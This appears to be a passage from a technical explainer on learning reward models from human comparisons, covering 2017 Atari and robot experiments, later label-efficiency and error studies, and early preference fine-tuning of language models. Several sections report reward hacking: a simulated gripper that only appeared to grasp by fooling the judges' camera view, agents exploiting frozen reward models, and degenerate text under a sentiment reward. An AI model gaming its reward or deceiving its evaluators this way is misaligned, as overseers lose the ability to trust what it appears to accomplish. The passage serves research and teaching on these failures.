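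An arbitrary zero point can cause trouble when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, as in the maze with the trapdoor. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by changing the tasks so that episode length did not vary. The robot simulations, which normally stop when the robot falls over, kept running, and falling carried a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the Atari games, the learning algorithm received no signal when a life or a game ended, so it treated play as one continuous episode.

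They made these changes because the end of an episode can reveal something about the task even when the reward is hidden, but the changes also meant that adding a constant to the reward at every step would no longer favour longer or shorter episodes. Knox and Stone had used a similar remedy for the far-sighted robots in their water maze. The agents in the 2017 experiments were far-sighted too, with discount factors of 0.99 for Atari and 0.995 for the robots.

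### Choosing which clips to compare

A reward model learns little from most pairs of clips, because it can already predict which clip the judge will choose. To find more useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. They normalised each model's output separately and used the average as the reward. A program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the judge's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

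Suppose three models give the first clip in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning. At least two of them must be wrong, so the judge's answer will correct something. For another pair, all three give the first clip a 50% chance. The average is the same, but the models agree, and the clips may be equally good. The program would choose to ask the judge about the first pair.

The three models share the same design and much of the same data, so they can all make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer was likely to improve the outcome, which is closer to what APRIL does.

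### Results on tasks with a known score

The main experiments used tasks that already had a reward function, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen so that the reward model couldn't use it. They also removed the robot tasks' penalty for large forces, because a person watching a clip can't see forces.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared agents trained on human labels with two baselines. One was an agent trained on the true reward in the usual way. The other learned from synthetic labels, produced by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

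The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or balancing a pendulum, with 700 human labels for each. Contractors who had never seen the environments labeled six of the tasks, and one author labeled the other two because time was short. With these labels, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although progress was less steady. Human labels were at best as efficient as synthetic ones and at worst half as efficient, meaning that half as many synthetic labels achieved the same result.

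People did clearly better than the program on one task, which involved a four-legged robot called Ant. The judges had instructions to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and only then at its speed. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. Whoever wrote the instructions deserves part of the credit, since they directed the judges to an intermediate step that the robot needed to learn.

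With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which is surprising because the labels came from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward, which makes it easier to learn from. In the conference version, they add that differences in reward scale or in a setting that encourages exploration could also explain the result.

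Atari was harder. The agents played seven games, and contractors gave 5,500 labels for each. Synthetic labels alone showed how far the method could go without human error:

| Game | Synthetic labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually close, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but substantial improvement |
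| Enduro | Difficult to learn with either |

Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels were worth about 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest the gap may come from mistakes, disagreement between contractors on the same run, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in a few stages of training. They did not measure how much each contributed.

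In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because clips of under two seconds are confusing to watch. The program that gave synthetic labels avoided this problem because it read the rewards directly. So the failure seems to come from what people could see in the clips rather than from the use of comparisons.

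In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained on the true reward with the same type of algorithm. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any of the true reward. Human judges, however, tended to prefer clips in which the agent was at least catching up to other cars.

Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the curves for synthetic labels and for the true reward are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot from run to run, so a small gap between human and synthetic labels on one task may be chance. The broader finding that agents can learn from human comparisons is more secure, because they did so on most of fifteen different tasks.

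### How much people had to judge

Contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues estimate about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. They conclude that asking for fewer labels would no longer save much money overall.

Christiano and colleagues put the share of the agent's behaviour that people judged at less than 1% in the paper, but at about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website. The Atari settings they report support the paper's figure, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million steps of training.

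Watching all 50 million steps at normal speed would take more than 900 hours, but the judges worked for only about five. Most of that saving comes from using a reward model to predict human judgements, so that people can skip most of the play. This would also be possible if people marked individual recorded clips as good or bad instead of comparing them.

### A backflip without a reward function

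The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function at all. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, during which the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

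According to the post, OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. The function multiplied a measure of backward rotation by a factor that increased with the robot's height, and included smaller terms for its movements. The robot learned to flip, but OpenAI found the result much less elegant than the backflip trained on comparisons. Judging a backflip evidently took less work than defining one. However, this is a single case, and the people who developed the method also judged the result.

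Two other behaviours took similar effort. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behaviour.

The researchers provided the labels for all three behaviours themselves. They knew the algorithm and the behaviour they wanted, so these demonstrations don't show that a newcomer could do the same. There was also no score to measure success, so readers have to judge it from the videos.

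The backflip also suits comparisons between clips better than TAMER's feedback on individual actions. A robot has to crouch, jump and rotate before it can land, and a trainer who marked each action would need to know which of those movements helped. Someone comparing clips only needs to recognise which attempt looks more like a backflip. The reward model and the policy, which is trained to maximise long-term reward, then have to learn which movements produce one.

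### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method to see how much each one mattered. They used 700 synthetic labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game for these tests.

One test compared relative and absolute judgements. Instead of picking the better clip, the program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict this number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice.

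The likely reason is that rewards varied greatly in size. The model learned the scores by minimising the squared error, which gives large scores a large influence. Suppose three clips have true scores of 1, 2 and 100. Predicting 90 for the last clip adds 100 to the total error. Swapping the scores of the first two adds only 2, although that mistake could lead the policy to prefer the worse behaviour. With comparisons, once the model assigns a high probability to the third clip beating the others, further comparisons with the same result hardly change it, so the pairs it still gets wrong have more influence on the fit.

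On Atari, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. The Atari experiments clipped every reward to between −1 and +1, so the model had to learn little more than whether a reward was positive or negative. This removed the large differences in scale that caused trouble in the robot tasks. The advantage of comparisons in those tasks therefore seems to come from how the model handled the size of the scores, and a different way of fitting the scores might have reduced it.

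The test also left out the main reason for using comparisons, because a program that reads the true reward is perfectly consistent whether it gives comparisons or scores. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because they found that people give them much more consistently than scores, especially for the robot tasks and the new behaviours. They report this only as an observation, without measurements, but it is plausible given how much people's marks shifted in the virtual dog experiment. Later experiments tested more directly how many labels comparisons save.

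### Clips or single frames

In another test, the program compared single frames of the robots' movement instead of 1.5-second clips. Performance fell considerably, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that reaching the same result with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.

Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depended on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clips further saved almost no time. For longer clips, the time to answer grew in proportion to the length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range, which were one to two seconds long.

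This choice makes behaviour harder to judge when its value only becomes clear later. If an agent makes a move that produces a good result ten seconds later, no clip contains both the move and its result. The policy can still learn the connection, because training adds up predicted rewards over a much longer time than a clip. But this only works if the judge recognises the result when it appears and the reward model predicts that judgement correctly. Judges also had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they could not guess at a cause the clip didn't show.

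### Endless rallies in Pong

Gathering all the labels at the start of training led to strange behaviour. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements.

The synthetic labels were all correct, so bad judgement can't explain this. The clips were the problem, because they came from an untrained policy. A player who moves at random often misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably gave plenty of evidence that missing was bad and little about what winning looked like. The reward model captured only part of the true reward. Once the policy had learned to return every ball, it faced situations the labels barely covered, and no new comparisons were collected to correct the model.

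If labels were gathered throughout training, the judge would see the long rallies next to clips in which the agent scored, and would prefer the scoring clips. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns. Feedback continues automatically when a person trains the agent live, but a method that learns from recorded comparisons has to schedule new ones. A policy can still improve beyond the range in which its reward model is accurate, and this same weakness became a central problem when researchers applied the method to language models.

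### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

Fresh labels don't help if the judges can't see what matters. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The judges saw a flat image and could not tell how far apart the gripper and the object were.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. If a judge prefers clips that look like a grasp, the reward model learns to give high rewards to whatever looks like one. Hovering in front of the object earns the same reward as holding it and is probably easier to discover. The policy-gradient algorithm then makes hovering more likely because it earns a high reward, just as it would have done with grasping.

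OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth more easily. This fixed the particular problem without changing the training method. It worked because someone had noticed the false grasp and understood its cause. If a behaviour is harder to check, the judges might go on preferring the imitation without anyone finding out.

A trainer using praise and scolding might have scolded the attempts that visibly missed, but would still have praised the false grasp if they saw the same image. A second camera angle would have helped both this trainer and a person comparing attempts.

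### No test against punishment

None of the 2017 experiments compared human preferences with human praise and scolding. The baselines were the true reward and synthetic labels, and even the test with numerical scores used scores generated by a program. The results show that an agent can learn complex behaviour from comparisons with a modest amount of human time. They don't show that it would have learned less if people had marked the same clips as good or bad.

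Christiano and colleagues say they did not build on COACH because its agent learns only while a trainer is giving feedback, which would be infeasible for a game that takes thousands of hours of experience to learn well. This is an objection to live training, not to absolute marks themselves. They also note that TAMER relies on live ratings, and that researchers had used it for behaviour that an agent can learn much more quickly.

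The usual way of classifying these methods makes their differences hard to separate. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines learning from evaluative feedback as learning from a trainer who gives instant feedback on single decisions, and learning from preferences as learning from a person who chooses between two behaviours. Comparing typical examples of the two would change when the person judges, how much behaviour they judge and what form their answer takes, all at once. Results from separate papers don't provide a direct comparison either, because Deep TAMER was tested on only one game, Bowling, which was not among the seven that Christiano and colleagues used.

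A direct test of comparisons against good-or-bad labels would hold the rest of the method constant. Two groups of people would see the same recorded clips for the same number of hours. One group would mark each clip as good or bad, and the other would choose between pairs. Each group's answers would be used to train a reward model of the same design, and the same algorithm would train a policy on each reward model. Any difference in the policies' performance, beyond the variation between repeated runs, would come from the form of the judgement.

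## Since 2018: how many labels comparisons need and what errors do to them

The 2017 experiments showed that agents can learn from a few thousand comparisons, and sometimes from a few hundred. Researchers have since used video games and simulated robotics to study how few comparisons are enough and how many mistakes the method can tolerate. These settings have a known score, which lets researchers measure what an agent has learned.

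### How much information a label carries

A two-way comparison carries at most 1 bit of information, and it carries that much only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Mistakes lower the figure. If a judge gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the pair, the answer carries

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. This comes to 0.71 bits if 5% of answers are wrong and 0.53 bits if 10% are. Both rates are realistic. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that their human judges got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong. They assumed a pace of 750 labels per hour, so an hour of judging yields roughly 400 to 540 bits. Their largest experiments used 6,800 labels, about nine hours of work. At a 5% error rate that is less than 5,000 bits, or as much as a computer needs to store 600 characters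 of plain text.

An answer also provides less information if the reward model could have predicted it. When the model correctly gives one clip a 90% chance of being preferred, even a perfect judge's answer adds only 0.47 bits on average.

A rating on a ten-point scale could carry log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and the rater watches one clip instead of two. But it carries that much only if raters use all ten marks equally often and always give the same clip the same mark. Suppose a mark can be up to two points too high or too low, with all five possibilities equally likely. If we ignore the ends of the scale, the rating then carries only 1 bit, the same as a perfect comparison. Drift does more damage than random error because it does not average out. If a rater becomes two points harsher in the afternoon, the reward model learns that whatever the agent did in the afternoon was worse. A comparison avoids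 this because a harsher mood lowers the rater's opinion of both clips.

### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons teach little when neither clip contains anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards, most pairs show two clips in which nothing is gained, and the judge can only call a tie. Ibarz and colleagues therefore combined comparisons with demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games, which amounts to between 12 and 84 minutes of play per game. Training then went as follows:

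1. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations.
2. A judge compares up to 500 pairs of clips from this policy, and the reward model learns from the answers.
3. The policy trains for 50 million steps on the predicted reward, and keeps learning from the demonstrations too. The judge continues to compare new clips, but less and less often.

In some runs, a program also paired each early clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This added up to 1,000 labels without human labeling.

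Most of the experiments used synthetic labels, with budgets of 1,133 to 6,800 labels. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations and the smallest label budget did better than agents with the full budget and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, usually a single episode, helped considerably.

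Comparisons also let the agents outperform the expert who demonstrated the games. The expert lost at Pong by an average of 8 points, while the agents won by about 19. In Enduro, the expert drove so poorly that the demonstrations hurt the agents' performance.

In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface regularly. The agents never learned to do this with either kind of feedback, which limited their scores. As in 2017, the learning algorithm treated play as one endless episode, here with a small penalty whenever a game ended. The agent gained more from the extra time spent shooting than it lost through the penalty. Comparisons were also poor at conveying how many more points the game gives for bringing rescued divers to the surface than for hitting an enemy. A label records only which clip is better, so a clip worth 100 points gets the same label against a clip worth 10 as a clip worth 11 does.

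### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether a finished reward model guides an agent better than one that is still learning. They took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found behaviour that earned a high score from the reward model but not from the game. The predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. Researchers now call this over-optimisation, which means raising a reward model's score past the point where the quality it is meant to measure stops rising.

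The Pong agents of 2017 failed because all their labels came from an untrained policy. The frozen reward models were trained on labels from a whole training run, but that run was another agent's. A new agent takes a different path and reaches situations where nobody has corrected the model. If the judge is still comparing clips, the exploit soon shows up in them and loses its comparisons, and the model stops rewarding it. Ibarz and colleagues also saw performance dip temporarily in some runs with ongoing labeling, particularly when labels contained errors, but exploitation persisted only with frozen models.

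PAWS, a method from 2026, addresses the shift between the behaviour used to fit the reward model and the behaviour that appears once the policy trains on it. SP3O, also from 2026, drops the reward model, so the policy has no separate score to exploit, although mistakes in the comparisons can still affect the policy.

### Judges who try to help

Human labels worked better than synthetic labels only in BeamRider. They worked about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain only part of the difference. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to synthetic labels at the rate they had seen in human labels, performance hardly dropped in most games, though it dropped sharply in Montezuma's Revenge.

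The rest came from judges who rewarded what they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the judge preferred clips in which the character stayed alive, although the game's score does not penalise dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

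This resembles the problem with praising any step along the garden path in the dog-training experiments. The judges meant to encourage a useful intermediate step, and a far-sighted learner found a way to repeat that step without getting any further. The problem persisted even though comparisons had replaced marks and the instructions told judges to consider only the outcome visible in the clips. Each result rests on a single run with human labels, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the reward models' errors match what the judges preferred.

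### Reusing past experience

The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 learn from the current policy's most recent steps and then discard them. Other algorithms store every step and learn from it many times. If the reward model is also being learned, the stored rewards become outdated whenever new comparisons change it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating the reward of every stored step after each change.

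PEBBLE also postpones the questions. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a judge can say little about two clips of twitching. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent instead receives a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations:

r(s) = log (distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are situations the agent has already stored. The reward is high when s is far from all of them, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. As a result, the first clips differ enough for the judge to choose between them.

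On three simulated robots that had to walk or run, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic comparisons performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. A modernised version of the 2017 method, given up to 2,100 comparisons, fell short of its own algorithm trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards and exploring first both improved the result. Much of the saving in labels therefore came from better use of the agent's experience, not from changing what the judge was asked.

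Lee and colleagues also acted as judges themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, down from 900 in the 2017 demonstration, and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a chosen leg. A two-legged robot that walked on one leg scored top marks under the benchmark's hand-written reward, but after 200 comparisons it walked on both. As in 2017, the judges knew the algorithm well and nobody measured the quality of the new behaviours, so these numbers are closer to the best case than to what a newcomer should expect.

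Harder tasks typically use more than fifty comparisons. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) allowed PEBBLE 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons to train a robot arm to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. At 750 comparisons per hour, a person would need between 13 and 27 hours.

### Simulated judges who make mistakes

The usual synthetic labels contain no errors. *B-Pref* is a set of test tasks with less reliable judges. Each one departs from the perfect judge in a single way:

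| Simulated judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Noisy | Picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Gives the opposite of the right answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
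| Even-handed | Calls a tie if the totals are close |

The short-sighted judge multiplies a step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten get about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method coped with judges who skipped questions or called ties. On the four-legged robot, these judges were more useful than the perfect one, probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the model a distinction that hardly matters. Wrong answers were far more harmful, and both methods often did badly with the noisy judge and the mistaken one.

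This looks worse than the Atari result, where error rates of 5% to 10% had little effect on most games. The findings do not conflict, because the tasks, algorithms and numbers of labels all differed, but they show that no single error rate is safe in every setting.

Lee and colleagues also tried correcting for errors on one of the walking robots by training the reward model to predict a 95% chance, rather than 100%, for the chosen clip. It barely helped. They attribute this correction to Christiano and colleagues, but it differs from the 2017 formula described in the previous section. When the model is sure of one clip and a judge mistakenly picks the other, the 2017 formula reduces the push on the model to almost nothing, while the softened target leaves it at about 0.95 out of a possible 1. The poor result with softened targets is therefore little evidence about how well the 2017 formula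 works.

Another way to deal with errors is to ask several judges about each pair. If three people each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. That raises the information in the final label from 0.53 to 0.82 bits but takes three times as many judgments. Three different pairs with one judge each could provide up to 1.6 bits. Repetition makes sense only if the learning algorithm handles wrong labels badly, which *B-Pref* found to be the case.

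Choosing which pairs to label helped in some cases. On the four-legged robot, agents did better when a program picked pairs whose outcome the reward models could not predict confidently, even though more of those pairs were ties. The selection made no difference on PEBBLE's easier walking and running tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than random choice on Atari games.

### Summed reward or regret

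All of these methods assume that a judge adds up the reward earned inside each clip and tends to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people look instead at how well the agent is acting. They measure this by regret, the return an agent gives up by departing from the best possible policy. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

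regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from situation s.

In an example grid, every step gives a reward of −1 and an agent stands five steps from the goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

| Clip | Sum of rewards | V\* at the start | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
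| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the usual formula predicts that half of all judges will prefer the clip in which the agent walks away. With regret in place of summed reward, the same formula predicts a 98% chance that a judge will prefer the sensible clip. Summed reward and regret can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clips, so the car that is about to crash has the higher summed reward.

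A clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages, measured against the best policy. COACH treats a trainer's feedback as an advantage too, but one measured against the agent's current policy. On this account, comparisons and praise give a learner much the same information.

To test which account better fits people's actual choices, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers and taught them a delivery game. A van on a 10-by-10 grid gained 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for each move. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted these answers best, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward formula and 0.69 for a coin flip.

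Regret predicts people's answers better than summed reward does, but neither predicts them well. A loss of 0.62 means that the formula gave people's answers a typical probability of about 54%, and a loss of 0.57 means about 57%. Ties explain part of the poor fit, because no prediction can score better than 0.69 on a tie. Pairs with the same difference in summed reward give more convincing evidence for regret. Among these, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van in a better position, which summed reward alone cannot explain.

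Knox and colleagues then trained policies on the human answers. With about 180 comparisons or more, both methods came close to the best possible play. With about 18 to 90, the regret method did so more often. The summed-reward method's first results were worse than moving at random, and it did this well only after the researchers collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve it.

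The dispute also matters for the missing zero point, because comparisons of regret depend on it and comparisons of summed reward do not. If each step in the grid earned +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever, and steps towards it would no longer have the lowest regret. So when people who judge by regret prefer the agent that approaches the goal, they show that each step has a negative reward. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one, and that comparisons of summed reward sometimes do not.

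Using regret has two drawbacks. The fitting algorithm has to calculate how well the best policy would do under every reward it tests, which takes a lot of computation. Knox and colleagues approximated this using a collection of policies prepared in advance, on small grids where the reward was a weighted sum of known features. The theory also assumes that judges recognise the best behaviour when they see it, whereas one attraction of comparisons was that people could judge a backflip without knowing how to perform one.

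If people judge by regret but the reward model is fitted as if they compared total rewards, it learns the advantage of each step, which is then mistakenly used as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. In the grid, the model would learn 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that always took the highest-scoring next step would still reach the goal, as TAMER's short-sighted agent does when its trainer looks ahead. This may be part of why the usual method works despite describing people poorly.

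### Comparisons against ratings and other feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, put comparisons next to five alternatives. They used ten simulated tasks: six with moving robots, one with a robot arm and three in traffic. A program with access to the true reward produced 10,000 labels of each type:

- a rating of one clip from 1 to 10
- a comparison of two clips
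- a demonstration by an expert policy
- a correction, which replaces a clip with a better one from the same starting point
- a description, which gives a score to a whole group of similar moments
- a comparison of two such groups

When the labels had no errors, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions usually gave the best results, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. Plain comparisons were not generally better than the other labels. On some tasks, including the swimmer and a four-legged robot, training on any of these labels gave much worse results than training on the true reward.

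The success of descriptions would be hard to repeat with people, because the program computed the average true reward of each group, and few people could put a number on "moments like these". The ratings are more likely to work with people, who routinely give them. The ten-point scale also avoids the enormous differences in size that probably spoiled the 2017 test with exact scores.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue more directly for ratings, because a comparison carries only one bit and cannot express that both clips are bad. They also cite a 2024 study by White and colleagues in which people found rating less tiring than comparing and had more success with it. That study comes closest to the direct test of comparisons against absolute labels that was missing in 2017, and it favours ratings.

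Earlier methods for learning from ratings divided the range of possible returns into fixed bands, one for each mark, and pulled every clip towards the middle of its band. Kharyal and colleagues use only the order of the marks. Their method, R4, draws one clip from each class, say one bad, one neutral and one good. It adds up the predicted rewards, ranks the three totals and compares these ranks with the human marks:

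loss = average of (predicted rank − human mark)²

Suppose the marks are 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks the same clips 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67, and training changes the rewards until the first clip outranks the third. Ordinary ranks jump when two totals cross, which gives the algorithm no direction for improvement, so R4 uses smoothed ranks.

R4 in effect converts ratings into comparisons, so a few ratings can order many pairs. Someone who rates 30 clips, ten in each of three classes, orders 300 pairs while watching each clip only once. But one wrong rating also affects many pairs. If someone rates a bad clip "good", it ranks above all ten neutral clips, whereas a mistaken comparison affects one pair. Kharyal and colleagues prove that their loss admits every reward function consistent with the ratings and no others, but the proof assumes the ratings contain no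 errors.

The conversion also loses some of the information that ratings were supposed to add. Like comparison-based methods, R4 has no zero point, so with clips of equal length it learns only that a batch was worse than higher-rated clips, not that the whole batch was bad.

The virtual dog experiment showed that people's standards shift as the agent improves. R4 allows for this by first distinguishing finely among poor behaviours, then merging them into a single low class once better clips appear. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 matched or beat earlier rating-based and comparison-based methods in simulations. When people supplied the ratings on two robot tasks, it beat the earlier rating method, although the participants differed widely.

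Ratings look better when watching clips takes most of the judge's time and a coarse scale is enough. Comparisons are safer when a judge's standards drift, when several judges use the scale differently, or when all the clips would get the same rating but their differences still matter.

### What theory says about the extra cost

If a comparison carries so little information, learning from comparisons might be expected to take far more experience than learning from rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that for many preference models the extra cost is small or nil. For judges whose choices depend on an underlying reward, their proof converts comparisons back into rewards:

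1. Choose one run of the task as a fixed yardstick.
2. When the learning algorithm needs the reward of a new run, ask the judge to compare that run with the yardstick many times.
3. Calculate the difference in reward from the share of wins. If the new run wins 73 times out of 100, the Bradley-Terry formula gives ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.
4. Pass this estimate to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors.

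The method collects no comparisons for a new run if earlier answers already determine its reward closely enough. The agent then needs about as much experience as it would with true rewards, plus a limited number of comparisons. Some judges' choices fit no reward, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For these judges, Wang, Liu and Jin look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. They find it by treating the problem as a two-player game.

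The conversion assumes that the formula linking rewards to choices is known, and that the chance of winning changes noticeably with the reward across the whole range. It also assumes that the true reward belongs to a reasonably simple family, and that the judge answers independently each time, but a person who sees the same pair 100 times will mostly repeat the first answer.

The method depends on the judge making mistakes, because a judge who always prefers the better run never reveals how much better it is. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize, which is 9 in one version and 11 in another. A judge who compares single outcomes without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both versions, although the gamble is worth taking only when the prize is 11. Random errors on close pairs provide the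 missing information about size, while errors unrelated to the pair, like those of *B-Pref*'s mistaken judge, only obscure it.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks in which the learner gets a single reward at the end of each run. Replacing that reward with comparisons doesn't change the guarantee on how much experience the learner needs, again assuming that judges' choices follow a Bradley-Terry-type formula. However, because comparisons reveal only differences between runs, the algorithm needs an extra term to keep it from overestimating the best policy's reward.

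Guarantees of this kind describe how the number of comparisons needed grows as a task becomes larger or the required precision increases, but not whether a particular robot will need 50 or 20,000.

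## Since 2019: preference models for language models

Writing has no built-in score, unlike video games and robot simulations. A program can count the words that a summary shares with one written by a person, but a summary can share many words and still be false. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried a reward model instead in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

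### One score for a whole answer

The policy is a language model that writes an answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Judges read several complete answers to the same prompt (the text the model responds to) and pick the best. The reward model takes the prompt and one answer as input and outputs a single number. The 2017 reward model scored every step of a clip, whereas the policy now receives one score at the end, without discounting, and the learning algorithm must determine which tokens helped.

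The reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so it doesn't have to learn English from the labels. Ziegler and colleagues showed judges four answers at a time, because reading the prompt takes effort and more options make better use of it. They extended the Bradley-Terry formula to four options:

P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4))

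If four options have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their chances of being chosen are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. A choice among four options carries up to 2 bits of information, twice the maximum for a choice between two.

Choices among answers, like choices between clips, don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting model's answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With one score per answer, the choice of zero is normally harmless. But they also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any story continuation without a full stop in the expected place, regardless of the reward model's score. This works as a punishment only because typical answers score about 0. If they scored −5, leaving out the full stop would increase the reward.

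### A penalty for drifting

A policy trained only to raise the reward model's score can stop writing English. In one trial without any restraint, the reward was an automatic measure of positive sentiment, and the policy continued a love story with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, ρ)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, ρ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise.

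For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1. A summary that has become eight times as probable as it was at the start of training then loses 0.1 × log 8 = 0.21 from its score, and one that has become half as probable gains 0.07. For the happy story continuations, they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence near 10. A typical continuation was then about 22,000 times as probable as at the start, which is a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

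The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

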